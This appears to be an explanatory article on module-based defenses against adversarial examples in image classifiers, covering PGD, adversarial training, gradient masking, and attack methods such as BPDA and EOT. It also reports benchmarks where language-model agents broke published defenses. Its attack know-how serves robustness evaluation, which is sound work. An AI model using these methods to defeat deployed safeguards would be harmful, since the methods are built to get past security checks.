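# Architectural Modules as Built-In Defenses Against Adversarial Examples

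## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the idea of a built-in defense

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. The input is usually a photograph. For example, an image classifier may correctly label a picture of a bear, but output "truck" after an attacker shifts the pixel values by amounts that a casual viewer would take for noise. Researchers have known about this weakness of deep neural networks since 2013. The most trusted remedy is adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. It is slow and reduces accuracy on ordinary images, so many researchers have looked for a remedy in the design of the network instead. They add a module, which can be a layer, block, activation function, front end or output layer, meant to make the network harder to fool.

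### Budgets, access and accuracy

Given an image x with true label y, an attacker looks for a small perturbation δ such that the network misclassifies x + δ. A norm measures the size of δ, which must not exceed a limit ε, called the perturbation budget.

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32 color images in ten classes that much of this research uses, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, each red, green or blue value may change by at most 8. The ℓ2 norm is the length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the usual CIFAR-10 budget is 0.5 with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. The two budgets allow quite different perturbations, so a robustness figure means very little without its norm and ε. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of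 about 1.74, far over the ℓ2 budget, while changing one value by half its range is within the ℓ2 budget but exceeds the ℓ∞ budget.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its weights. A black-box attacker can only query the model, or must build the examples on a substitute and hope that they transfer. This access makes a large difference. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with examples built by the same seven-step method on different networks. Accuracy fell to 50.0% when they built the examples on the network itself, to 64.2% when they used an independently trained copy, but just to 86.0% when they used a copy trained only on ordinary images.

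An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong class. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) points out that defenders should test against untargeted attacks, because a model that resists them also resists targeted ones.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines robust accuracy as the share of test images for which no successful perturbation exists within the budget. Evaluators can't check every perturbation within the budget, so they run an attack, or a standard set of attacks such as AutoAttack, and measure the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. This share is an upper bound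 on robust accuracy, because a better attack might find successful perturbations that the earlier ones missed.

### How PGD finds an adversarial example

The basic white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It climbs the model's loss L, the number that training tries to make small, by repeating one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

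Here θ stands for the network's weights and α for the step size. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which each pixel value should move to increase the loss, and the sign function keeps only that direction, so every value moves by the same amount. The projection Π pulls anything that has left the budget back to its edge. (This is the ℓ∞ version. For ℓ2, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length.)

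A classifier with two features is enough to show how a step works. Its score is s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.3, where a positive score means class A and a negative score means class B. The input (0.60, 0.40) belongs to class A and scores 0.30, so the classifier classifies it correctly. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.10, the attacker can choose any x₁ from 0.50 to 0.70 and any x₂ from 0.30 to 0.50.

PGD usually starts from a random point in that box, say (0.53, 0.43), where the score is 0.07. The logistic loss for a class A input is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), and its gradient at this point is about (−0.97, 1.45). Only the signs matter, so x₁ decreases and x₂ increases. A step of size 0.05 leads to (0.48, 0.48). Since 0.48 is below the box's lower limit for x₁, the projection moves x₁ back to 0.50. The new point, (0.50, 0.48), scores −0.14, so the classifier now outputs class B. One more step would reach the corner (0.50,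 0.50), which has the lowest score in the box, −0.20.

An ℓ∞ attacker can lower a linear score like this one by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.10 × 5 = 0.50. That sum grows with the number of inputs. With 3,072 inputs and an average absolute weight of 0.01, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can shift the score by almost 1, though no single pixel changes noticeably.

Because deep networks aren't linear, PGD could in principle get stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended in different places but at very similar loss values, which led them to conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They based this conjecture on fairly conventional networks, and the loss values might not be so similar in a network with an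 unusual layer.

### Adversarial training and its price

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the perturbation that raises the loss most, and the outer minimization is the training, which chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. In practice, for each small batch of images, the training procedure runs a few PGD steps on each image and then updates the weights on the perturbed images as if they were ordinary data.

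Every PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so training with K steps costs roughly K + 1 times as much as ordinary training, by the estimate of Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*. They compared three ways of training the same wide residual network on CIFAR-10, all tested at ε = 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Training time (minutes) |
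|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| "Free", 8 repeats per batch | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| 7-step PGD | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

The zero in the top row is why the field exists. The middle row shows a shortcut from Shafahi and colleagues, who repeat each batch several times and use each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. This seems to add robustness without extra training time, but the ordinary run in that comparison was itself slow. *Fast is better than free*, a follow-up from 2020, notes that the shortcut still needs over 10 hours on CIFAR-10, where ordinary training can finish in minutes. Training on one-step attacks is faster still, but it is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the one-step attack but has no defense against PGD. *SORA* (2026) aims to keep the speed of one-step training while avoiding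 this overfitting.

How much the extra computation of adversarial training matters depends on scale. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) reports that one adversarial training run of a small residual network on CIFAR-10 takes about 1 hour 22 minutes on a single modern GPU, which few laboratories would consider a burden. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used over 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train their best CIFAR-10 model. By their count, an ordinary training iteration takes about as much computation as three forward passes, while theirs takes nine times as much, or 27 passes: twenty for the ten PGD steps, one for the clean image's scores, and six for a loss that compares clean and attacked outputs.

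The loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training is easier to overlook, because papers on robust models rarely report how accurate the same architecture is without it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides that figure for nearly all of the 186 robust models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The average loss was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget and 3.5 under the weaker ℓ2 budget. It was 8.5 points on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. About half of these comparisons use the accuracy of a related architecture because nobody has published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average losses range from 4.0 to 14.0 points, so the loss isn't an artifact of these substitutions.

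### Why look for robustness in the design

The obvious motive was to save computation. A module that worked by itself would remove the need for the inner loop of adversarial training, and some modules add almost no computation to ordinary training. For instance, *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) advertised an activation function that fits nearly any existing network "with no significant overhead".

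In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) criticize adversarial training for overfitting to the kind of attack it trains on, as well as for requiring more compute and reducing clean accuracy. The original experiments provide some evidence of this overfitting. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on handwritten digits with ε = 0.3 resisted attacks well up to that limit, but its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond it. The hope was that a defense built into the network's structure would not depend on anyone's choice of norm and ε.

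Human vision seems to show that robust recognition is possible without any adversarial training. Salvatore and colleagues write that after a decade of work, networks are still nowhere near as robust as people. The argument is good but weaker than it looks, because people mostly, but not completely, ignore adversarial perturbations. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. People chose the version altered to raise a network's "cat" score slightly but reliably more often, even though neither picture showed anything most viewers would call a cat.

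Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would classify about 90% of attacked test images correctly. Three members of their team classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network, and the estimate assumes that people would get all the others right. Human accuracy falls short of 100% because some attacked images no longer clearly show their original class. The estimate is rough, since only three people took part and the attack was designed to fool a network rather than people, but it suggests that 100% may be the wrong target. Perhaps the best argument for working on design is their estimate, extrapolated from their training runs, that reaching human performance by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ operations. They conclude that progress needs better training algorithms and better architectures.

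Researchers have tried a wide range of modules. Some clean up a network's internal features (denoising blocks) or suppress most of them (sparse activations and channel selection). Others inject random noise or imitate the early stages of biological vision. Neural ODE and deep equilibrium layers replace a stack of layers with the solution of an equation. Capsule networks group neurons into vectors and often check a prediction by reconstructing the image. Redesigned output layers change how the network turns features into class scores. Other modules provably limit how much the output can change when the input changes. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports robustness from a network of coupled oscillators.

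### Three ways to a higher score

A network may score higher under attack with a new module than without it for several reasons. The module might make the network's function less sensitive to its input, help adversarial training fit better, or keep the attack from finding adversarial examples that still exist. Each of these would raise the reported score, so judging the module requires finding out which of them happened.

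Lower sensitivity is the simplest gain. If we replace the two-feature classifier above with s = x₁ − x₂ + 0.3, the input (0.60, 0.40) scores 0.50, and the worst perturbation in the budget lowers that by 0.10 × 2 = 0.20. The score stays positive everywhere in the box, so no adversarial example exists there. Robustness depends on sensitivity relative to the margin, which is the distance between the score and zero. Dividing all the weights and the constant by ten would shrink the margin and the worst-case drop by the same factor, so no prediction would change.

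A module can also help the network learn from adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues found that robust classification needs a larger network than ordinary classification. Their smallest networks learned to classify ordinary images, but under PGD training they predicted a single class for every input. Widening the networks lowered the loss on adversarial examples. A module that adds parameters may therefore bring a real gain that a few extra ordinary channels would also have brought.

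A defense can make an attack fail without making the classifier robust. Putting a layer that rounds each feature to the nearest 0.1 in front of the original classifier, s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.3, does this. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and PGD never leaves its random start. That start, (0.53, 0.43), rounds to (0.5, 0.4) and scores 0.10, so the evaluator counts the input as robustly classified. But the corner (0.50, 0.50) is still within the budget and still scores −0.20. The adversarial example still exists, but the gradient no longer leads to it, a problem called gradient masking. An attacker who computes the gradient as if the rounding layer weren't there finds the corner in two steps.

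Some designers have openly tried to make adversarial examples harder to find. Xiao and colleagues, for example, wanted a network whose adversarial examples are "evasive rather than eliminated". Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented thirteen published defenses, including Xiao's activation function. Nearly all of them had survived attacks that their designers considered tailored to them. Adding adversarial training to such a module doesn't necessarily make it robust. Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the attack used in training can't find adversarial examples either, the network never learns to resist them.

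## Testing whether a module only hides gradients

To test whether a module makes a network robust or only hides its gradients, an evaluator first finds and works around any part of the network that interferes with the gradient. The evaluator then chooses a loss that the attack can increase by following the gradient, runs the attack until it stops improving, and repeats the test with attacks that don't use gradients.

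### How a design spoils the gradient

Some networks learn during training to have gradients that point the wrong way. In others, the design makes bad gradients unavoidable. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls the second kind obfuscated gradients and describes three forms.

A gradient is shattered when it doesn't exist or is wrong. The rounding layer in the previous section causes this, as can a layer that is differentiable in theory but numerically unstable in practice. Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. Each run draws different noise, so the gradient from one run may be a poor guide to the next. Exploding or vanishing gradients come from very long computations, such as a loop that feeds its output back in as input. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by one factor per pass through the loop. Over 50 passes,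 a factor of 0.5 shrinks the gradient to about 10⁻¹⁵ of its original size, and a factor of 1.5 enlarges it more than 600 million times.

To find out how common this was, Athalye and his colleagues examined the nine defenses at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that came with a claim of white-box robustness but no proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks circumvented six of these completely and one partly. The other two were versions of adversarial training, and their reported accuracy held up. Four of the broken defenses show the size of the drop:

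| Defense | Form of obfuscation | Accuracy its designers reported under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Image quilting and similar transformations | Shattered and stochastic | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

### Getting a usable gradient back

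For shattered gradients the tool is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Suppose one layer fⁱ has no useful derivative. Call its input a and its output b = fⁱ(a). The attacker picks a smooth function g that gives roughly the same output as fⁱ, runs the network forward with the real layer, and uses the derivative of g only on the way back:

$$\nabla_x L \approx \Big(\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}\Big)^{\top}\Big(\frac{\partial g}{\partial a}\Big)^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}$$

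PGD then uses this gradient as if it were exact. Many defenses clean up the image before classifying it, so the cleaned image is close to the original. In that case g can be the identity function, and the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image and applies it to the original. The two-step attack on the rounding layer in the previous section was BPDA with the identity.

Thermometer encoding needs a slightly different g. It turns each pixel value into a string of bits, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 with ten levels, and each bit jumps from 0 to 1 at its own threshold. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a ramp that starts at the threshold, and accuracy fell to 1% at half the usual perturbation budget. The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training, but against a weaker attack than BPDA. They reported 80% accuracy, which BPDA lowered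 to 30%, well below the 47% that Mądry and colleagues' network achieved without any encoding.

Each step of BPDA is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps than usual. The real layer must also stay in the forward pass. When Athalye and his colleagues used the smooth stand-in for both the forward and backward passes, the attack became many times weaker against one defense and useless against another.

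For stochastic gradients the tool is expectation over transformation, or EOT. If L_r(x) stands for the loss when the model makes the random draw r, the attacker maximizes the average loss over all draws. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a handful of samples gives an estimate:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r[L_r(x)] \approx \frac{\nabla_x L_{r_1}(x) + \cdots + \nabla_x L_{r_n}(x)}{n}$$

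At each PGD step, the attacker runs the model n times with fresh randomness and updates the input using the average of the n gradients. With ten draws per step, this attack reduced the accuracy of stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off neurons, to 0% at ε = 0.031. (The section on random noise covers how many draws other kinds of noise require.) The original test of that defense used a single gradient step. The original test of random resizing and padding used a small, fixed set of random patterns, and a larger attack was ruled out as "computationally impossible". The attack in that test had overfitted to the fixed patterns, and drawing new ones at each step solved the problem.

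An evaluator of a randomized model must also define a successful attack, because the same image may get different labels on different runs. For random resizing, Athalye and his colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image in all ten runs.

An attacker facing an iterative computation can either differentiate through the loop or bypass it. Differentiating through it is often easier than it looks. Tramèr and colleagues studied a defense that repeatedly compresses and restores an image to remove changes to single pixels. Its designers had never attacked the whole pipeline, although every operation in it was differentiable. A standard attack on the complete pipeline had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended network.

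When gradients vanish or explode inside a module's loop, an attacker can approximate the loop's gradient instead of differentiating through it. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model to move each image to a more probable one nearby. The PixelDefend paper dismissed an end-to-end attack partly because gradients vanish in the unrolled loop. But the purified image resembles the original, so Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) can treat the entire loop as the identity function when computing gradients.

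An attacker can also get around the loop, g, by reparameterization. This requires a differentiable function h whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The attacker then searches over z instead of x, using the gradient of f(h(z)), which does not involve g. This may fail in practice, as it did against Defense-GAN, which replaces an image of a handwritten digit with the closest image that a generator can produce. Athalye and his colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect projection would leave unchanged, but the real projection altered them. Their final attack on Defense-GAN, the defense they circumvented only partly, used BPDA instead and succeeded only 45% of the time.

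### Choosing what the attack maximizes

A perfectly differentiable network can still defeat PGD if the loss is a poor one. Most attacks maximize the cross-entropy loss. With z for the logits and p for the probabilities computed from them, its gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

When the network is very confident in the right class y, p_y is almost 1 and every other p_i is almost 0, so the gradient nearly disappears. If the correct logit is 200 above the others, each wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. Dividing all logits by 100 reduces the gap to 2 and restores the gradient without changing any prediction. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed this on a published CIFAR-10 model. The released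 model's gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and PGD achieved little. Rescaling the logits was enough to make the test much more accurate.

A better loss for such networks is the logit margin, the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. It is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the image, and it doesn't flatten out as confidence grows. An extreme rescaling of the logits could still cause problems, so Croce and Hein divide the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. In their comparison, the plain margin loss was up to 21% worse than this ratio on individual models and never more than 5% better.

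Targeting specific classes also helps. A multi-targeted attack on CIFAR-10 runs nine targeted attacks per image, one for each wrong class, and succeeds if any of them does. Each run has a simple goal, whereas an untargeted attack may keep pushing toward a class it can't reach within the budget.

Feature matching is useful when a defense includes a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. The attacker picks a clean image x_t from another class and looks for a perturbed image x′ that minimizes

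$$\|\Phi(x') - \Phi(x_t)\|_2^2$$

where Φ(x) stands for the network's internal features or its logits. If the match is good, any statistic that a detector computes from these features will look normal too. One detector that Tramèr and colleagues attacked adds random noise to each input and rejects the input if the logits shift too much. Its designers reported detecting 71.4% of attacks. They had even used EOT, but with a loss that produced abnormally confident predictions, which gave the attack away. Matching the logits of a clean image cut detection to 17%, and averaging that same loss over the noise cut it to zero. Feature matching probably works less well on adversarially trained networks, whose logits are hard to match in this way.

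### Steps, restarts and attacks by query

An attack that stops too early also makes a network look robust. Tramèr and colleagues describe an ensemble whose designers ran PGD for 10 steps of size ε/10. These steps cover at most ε in total, but the ℓ∞ box is 2ε wide, so an attack that starts near one side can't reach the other. This may explain why, unexpectedly, the designers got better results by starting from the original image than from a random point.

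To check convergence, the evaluator multiplies the number of steps by ten or more, tries several step sizes, and plots the loss. More steps alone aren't enough. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, the loss often levels off early at a poor value. The evaluator also runs the attack from several random starting points, which Tramèr and colleagues estimate can lower accuracy by 10% or more.

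The last step is to run attacks that don't use the model's own gradients. Score-based attacks estimate the gradient from how the model's class scores change as the input changes. Decision-based attacks use only the final label and search along the boundary between classes.

This is necessary even for an evaluator who has the weights, as finely quantized logits show. Suppose a designer takes the two-feature classifier from the previous section, s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.3, and rounds its score to the nearest 0.001. Almost no predictions change, but the score now consists of tiny flat steps with zero gradient. As with the rounding layer, PGD stays at its starting point, (0.53, 0.43), where the score is 0.070.

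An attacker who can only query the model raises x₁ by 0.01 and gets a score of 0.090. Raising x₂ by 0.01 instead gives 0.040. Dividing the changes in score by 0.01 gives slopes of 2 and −3, which are exactly the hidden weights. One step of size 0.05 against these slopes, followed by the projection, leads to (0.50, 0.48), where the score is −0.140 and the classifier outputs the wrong class. But the probes must be wide enough to cross a stair. A probe of 0.0001 changes the true score by at most 0.0003, which here leaves the rounded score unchanged.

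A white-box attacker could just delete the rounding, so finite differences are for cases where the flat or jagged part is built into the network. Tramèr and colleagues defeated k-winners-take-all with a related method that averages over a wide neighborhood. Applying finite differences to a CIFAR-10 image one value at a time takes 3,072 extra queries per step, so practical attacks probe random directions instead.

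Query attacks can also miss weaknesses. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) note that a form of gradient masking can neutralize score-based attacks, and that decision-based attacks may do poorly on randomized models. They therefore relied mainly on transfer, in which they had the defended model label the training images, trained a substitute on those labels, and attacked the substitute. Seven of the nine defenses they tested were less than 25% better than no defense. However, a failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't refute a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%.

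### Warning signs

Several patterns in a table of results suggest that the attacks have failed, and a reader can often spot them without running any code.

- Accuracy stays well above zero at a huge ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.5, an ℓ∞ attacker can turn every image into the same uniform gray. The classifier can give that gray image only one label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. The designers of one defense with error-correcting outputs reported nearly 40% at this budget.
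- Accuracy hardly falls as ε grows. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, and far more besides, so a flat curve is suspicious.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a worse result means that the gradients are misleading. For adversarially trained thermometer encoding, examples transferred from another network lowered accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack left it at 80%.
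- One-step attacks beat attacks with many steps. The longer attack is probably stuck at a local maximum of the loss.
- More steps keep lowering accuracy. The reported figure then depends on when the evaluator stopped, and the true value is lower by an unknown amount.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. A gradient should be a much better guide than 100,000 random guesses.

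Random perturbations can also succeed where a gradient attack fails because the classifier itself is random. Tramèr and colleagues tried random perturbations on a generative classifier that had withstood PGD, and its accuracy on handwritten digits fell below 50% after a few thousand tries per image. The classifier's randomness made it misclassify even clean images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could keep resubmitting the same image until it was misclassified.

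Published results with no obvious warning sign don't rule out that a module only hides gradients. The results for the noise-based detector had no such sign, partly because they included so few figures, and the detector still failed completely.

### AutoAttack and what it misses

So many evaluations went wrong because of bad settings that Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a test with no settings to choose. It runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as robust only if it survives all of them. The first two are versions of Auto-PGD. One maximizes cross-entropy, and the other uses a logit-ratio loss aimed at nine target classes. Both start with a step size of 2ε and check their progress at fixed iterations. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, they halve the step size and return to the best point so far. The third attack, FAB,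 uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that crosses into each target class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10%. This makes AutoAttack a good way to catch weak evaluations, but they recommend it only as a minimal test.

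AutoAttack's limits matter most for unusual modules. Three of its four attacks need gradients, and the standard version takes each gradient from a single run of the model, so noise in a random layer can send them in the wrong direction. If a layer isn't differentiable, these three attacks may get no gradient at all. With an iterative layer, the gradient may vanish, explode or come from an inaccurate approximation. That leaves only Square Attack, which uses class scores, and a module can make those noisy or flat too. Even Auto-PGD does worse on models with masked gradients. With the cross-entropy loss, it beat all six versions of PGD that Croce and Hein tried on 32 of 43 models. Most of the exceptions had masked gradients, and a very large fixed step worked better on them.

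### Why tailored attacks also fail

An adaptive attack is supposed to close these gaps. By 2020 nearly all new defenses were tested with one, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Yet Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen defenses from recent major conferences and broke all of them. Most turned out to be no more robust than a baseline model.

Breaking these defenses took no new techniques. Designers had often tested their defense with an attack that broke an earlier one, making few changes to it. Others had added so many terms to the loss that it was hard to tell which one was weakening the attack. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues looked for the one or two components that a defense depended on, wrote a loss in which a higher value always meant a stronger attack, and added complications only when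 plain gradient descent failed. In the generative classifier, for instance, only one of the four terms in the class score mattered, and attacking that term alone brought accuracy below 5%.

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" concludes that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defenses it examined. It doesn't claim that the underlying ideas are worthless. Some versions of these defenses might add robustness, but designers who want to show this have to try much harder to break them. The statement "we also tested an adaptive attack" in a paper about a new module is therefore weak evidence of robustness. It is more useful to know which component the attack targeted, which loss it used, and what else the designers tried.

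### How much of the work a machine can do

Language model agents have since automated part of this work. The benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) contains 51 implementations of defenses from real research code and 24 that Google had rewritten as clean teaching exercises. An agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 images, and it breaks the defense if it reduces accuracy to less than half of the clean accuracy. This is easier than finding the true robust accuracy.

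Their agent worked in four stages. With Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it produced a working forward pass for 31 of the 51 real defenses, made 22 differentiable, got a useful one-step attack on 13, and broke 11. When it had a forward pass but no gradient, the obstacle was almost always a component with no straightforward differentiable version. The agent never found a fix when the gradient existed but didn't help the attack. BPDA and related methods were designed to solve these problems.

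In the final version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their best ensemble of agents broke 87% of the teaching exercises and 37% of the real defenses. The strongest single model they name, Claude Opus 4, broke 79% and 30%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so an agent could probably do better today. A successful attack proves that a module can be broken, since anyone can check the adversarial examples, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that the module is robust.

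*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) tries to automate the diagnosis with a quick screening step that checks for gradient masking before the compute-heavy attacks begin. It flags a model when at least two of three measurements are too high: the average size of the loss gradient, the gap between white-box and black-box results, and the gradient's sensitivity to noise. The reported detection rate is 92%, but on only twelve known cases, all on CIFAR-10, and Talluri chose the gradient threshold to reach that rate on those same cases. The first measurement also counts large gradients as a sign of masking, so the quantized classifier above, whose gradient is exactly zero, would get the best possible score on it. Its gradient would presumably not react to noise either, so only the gap between white-box and black-box results could be too high, and a flag requires two measurements.

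*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of attacks. It uses minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each image. If d(x) is the size of the perturbation found for image x, robust accuracy at any budget ε is the share of images with d(x) > ε. One run therefore gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget, including the huge budgets where masking often becomes visible. An algorithm then picks the combination of attacks that comes closest to the full pool's best result for a given number of queries.

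On 13 models that Scionis and colleagues had set aside for testing, the largest ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 at the usual ℓ2 budget, and 1.5 points stronger on average. At the usual ℓ∞ budget, it matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 and was 0.2 points weaker on average. But all the attacks in the pool are white-box and need gradients, and the researchers say that defenses with obfuscated gradients or non-differentiable parts "are not faithfully evaluated". Somebody still has to find a way to get a usable gradient from such a module before the automated test is very informative.

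## Measuring what a module adds to adversarial training

A sound attack gives a believable robust accuracy for the network with the module. The module's gain is the difference between this accuracy and that of a matched baseline, a network without the module but with similar size, training recipe, data and compute. The baseline has to match because ordinary training choices can change robust accuracy by a few percentage points, which is as much as designers often claim for their modules.

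### Size, compute and the inert version

Larger networks benefit more from adversarial training, so the baseline should get about as many extra parameters as the module adds, for instance through wider layers.

Compute needs its own control. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a small wide residual network, WideResNet-82-8, with the same compute as the previous CIFAR-10 record holder, WideResNet-70-16. (The first number is the depth in layers, and the second multiplies the width.) The small network had 79 million parameters against 267 million, but it trained on more images and scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, against 70.69% for the larger one. They also fitted a formula for the loss of an adversarially trained network:

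$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains at any scale. The other letters are fitted constants, although B and E also depend on image quality. Such a formula can estimate what a plain network would achieve with the module's extra compute. Near the best balance of N and D, a network of half the size needs only about 10% more compute to reach the same loss, so a small mismatch in parameters matters less than a mismatch in compute.

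Some designers control for computation from the start. Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, fixed the number of arithmetic operations, then divided them between depth and width. Their networks consistently beat standard wide residual networks.

A stricter control is an inert version of the module, which keeps everything the module adds except the mechanism that is supposed to provide robustness. For example, a denoising block contains a filter, a convolution and a shortcut connection, and its inert version drops only the filter. The section on feature-denoising blocks reports such a test. If the inert version scores as high as the real one, the gain came from the extra layers.

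### When to stop training

Adversarially trained networks often get worse on test images as training continues, whereas networks trained on ordinary images usually keep improving. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) call this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, which lowers the learning rate after 100 and 150 passes through the training data. Accuracy on attacked test images was 56.8% shortly after the learning rate was first lowered but fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept improving. On ImageNet with ε = 4/255, accuracy under attack fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

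Comparing a module's best checkpoint with the baseline's last one can therefore show an eight-point gain even when the module adds nothing. Something similar happened with TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against stability under attack. Its designers reported 56.6% accuracy under PGD, which looked like a large advance. Rice and colleagues got 56.8% from plain adversarial training by stopping early, and when they ran TRADES to the end, its accuracy fell to 49.4%. They report that early stopping matches virtually all the gains that newer methods had claimed by then, including those from feature denoising.

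Comparing both networks at their last checkpoint can also mislead, because a module that only slows robust overfitting would look better at the end of training but no better at its best point. Reporting results from both the best and last checkpoints is safer, with the best checkpoint chosen on separate validation images. Rice and colleagues selected their "best" figures on the test set, which makes them slightly optimistic.

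Robust overfitting also depends on the amount of data. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) compared runs with and without synthetic images. Without them, early stopping took effect after fewer than 90 of 400 epochs. With 20 million synthetic images, the best checkpoint came at the end of training. A module that helps mainly by slowing robust overfitting would probably lose its advantage with that much synthetic data.

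### Settings that matter more than many modules

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, compared the training settings of 21 methods and found them highly inconsistent. Weight decay, a penalty that pulls a network's weights toward zero, was 0.0001 in some papers, 0.0002 in others and 0.0005 in the rest. They then varied such settings one at a time on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255:

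| Change | Network | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 | WideResNet-34-10 | 46.43% → 52.19% |
| Optimizer from SGD with momentum to Adam | ResNet-18 | 48.51% → 44.04% |
| Double the width | WideResNet-34-10 to 34-20 | 52.19% → 53.26% |
| Label smoothing from 0 to 0.2 | WideResNet-34-10 | 52.19% → 53.00% |
| Activation from ReLU to softplus, a smooth version of it | WideResNet-34-10 | 52.19% → 52.70% |

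Raising the weight decay of TRADES from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added about three points of robust accuracy. This was over five times the effect of doubling the width, which roughly quadruples the number of parameters. Clean accuracy stayed at about 86% for both weight decay values, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the gain. The retrained models beat the best comparable results on the AutoAttack leaderboard.

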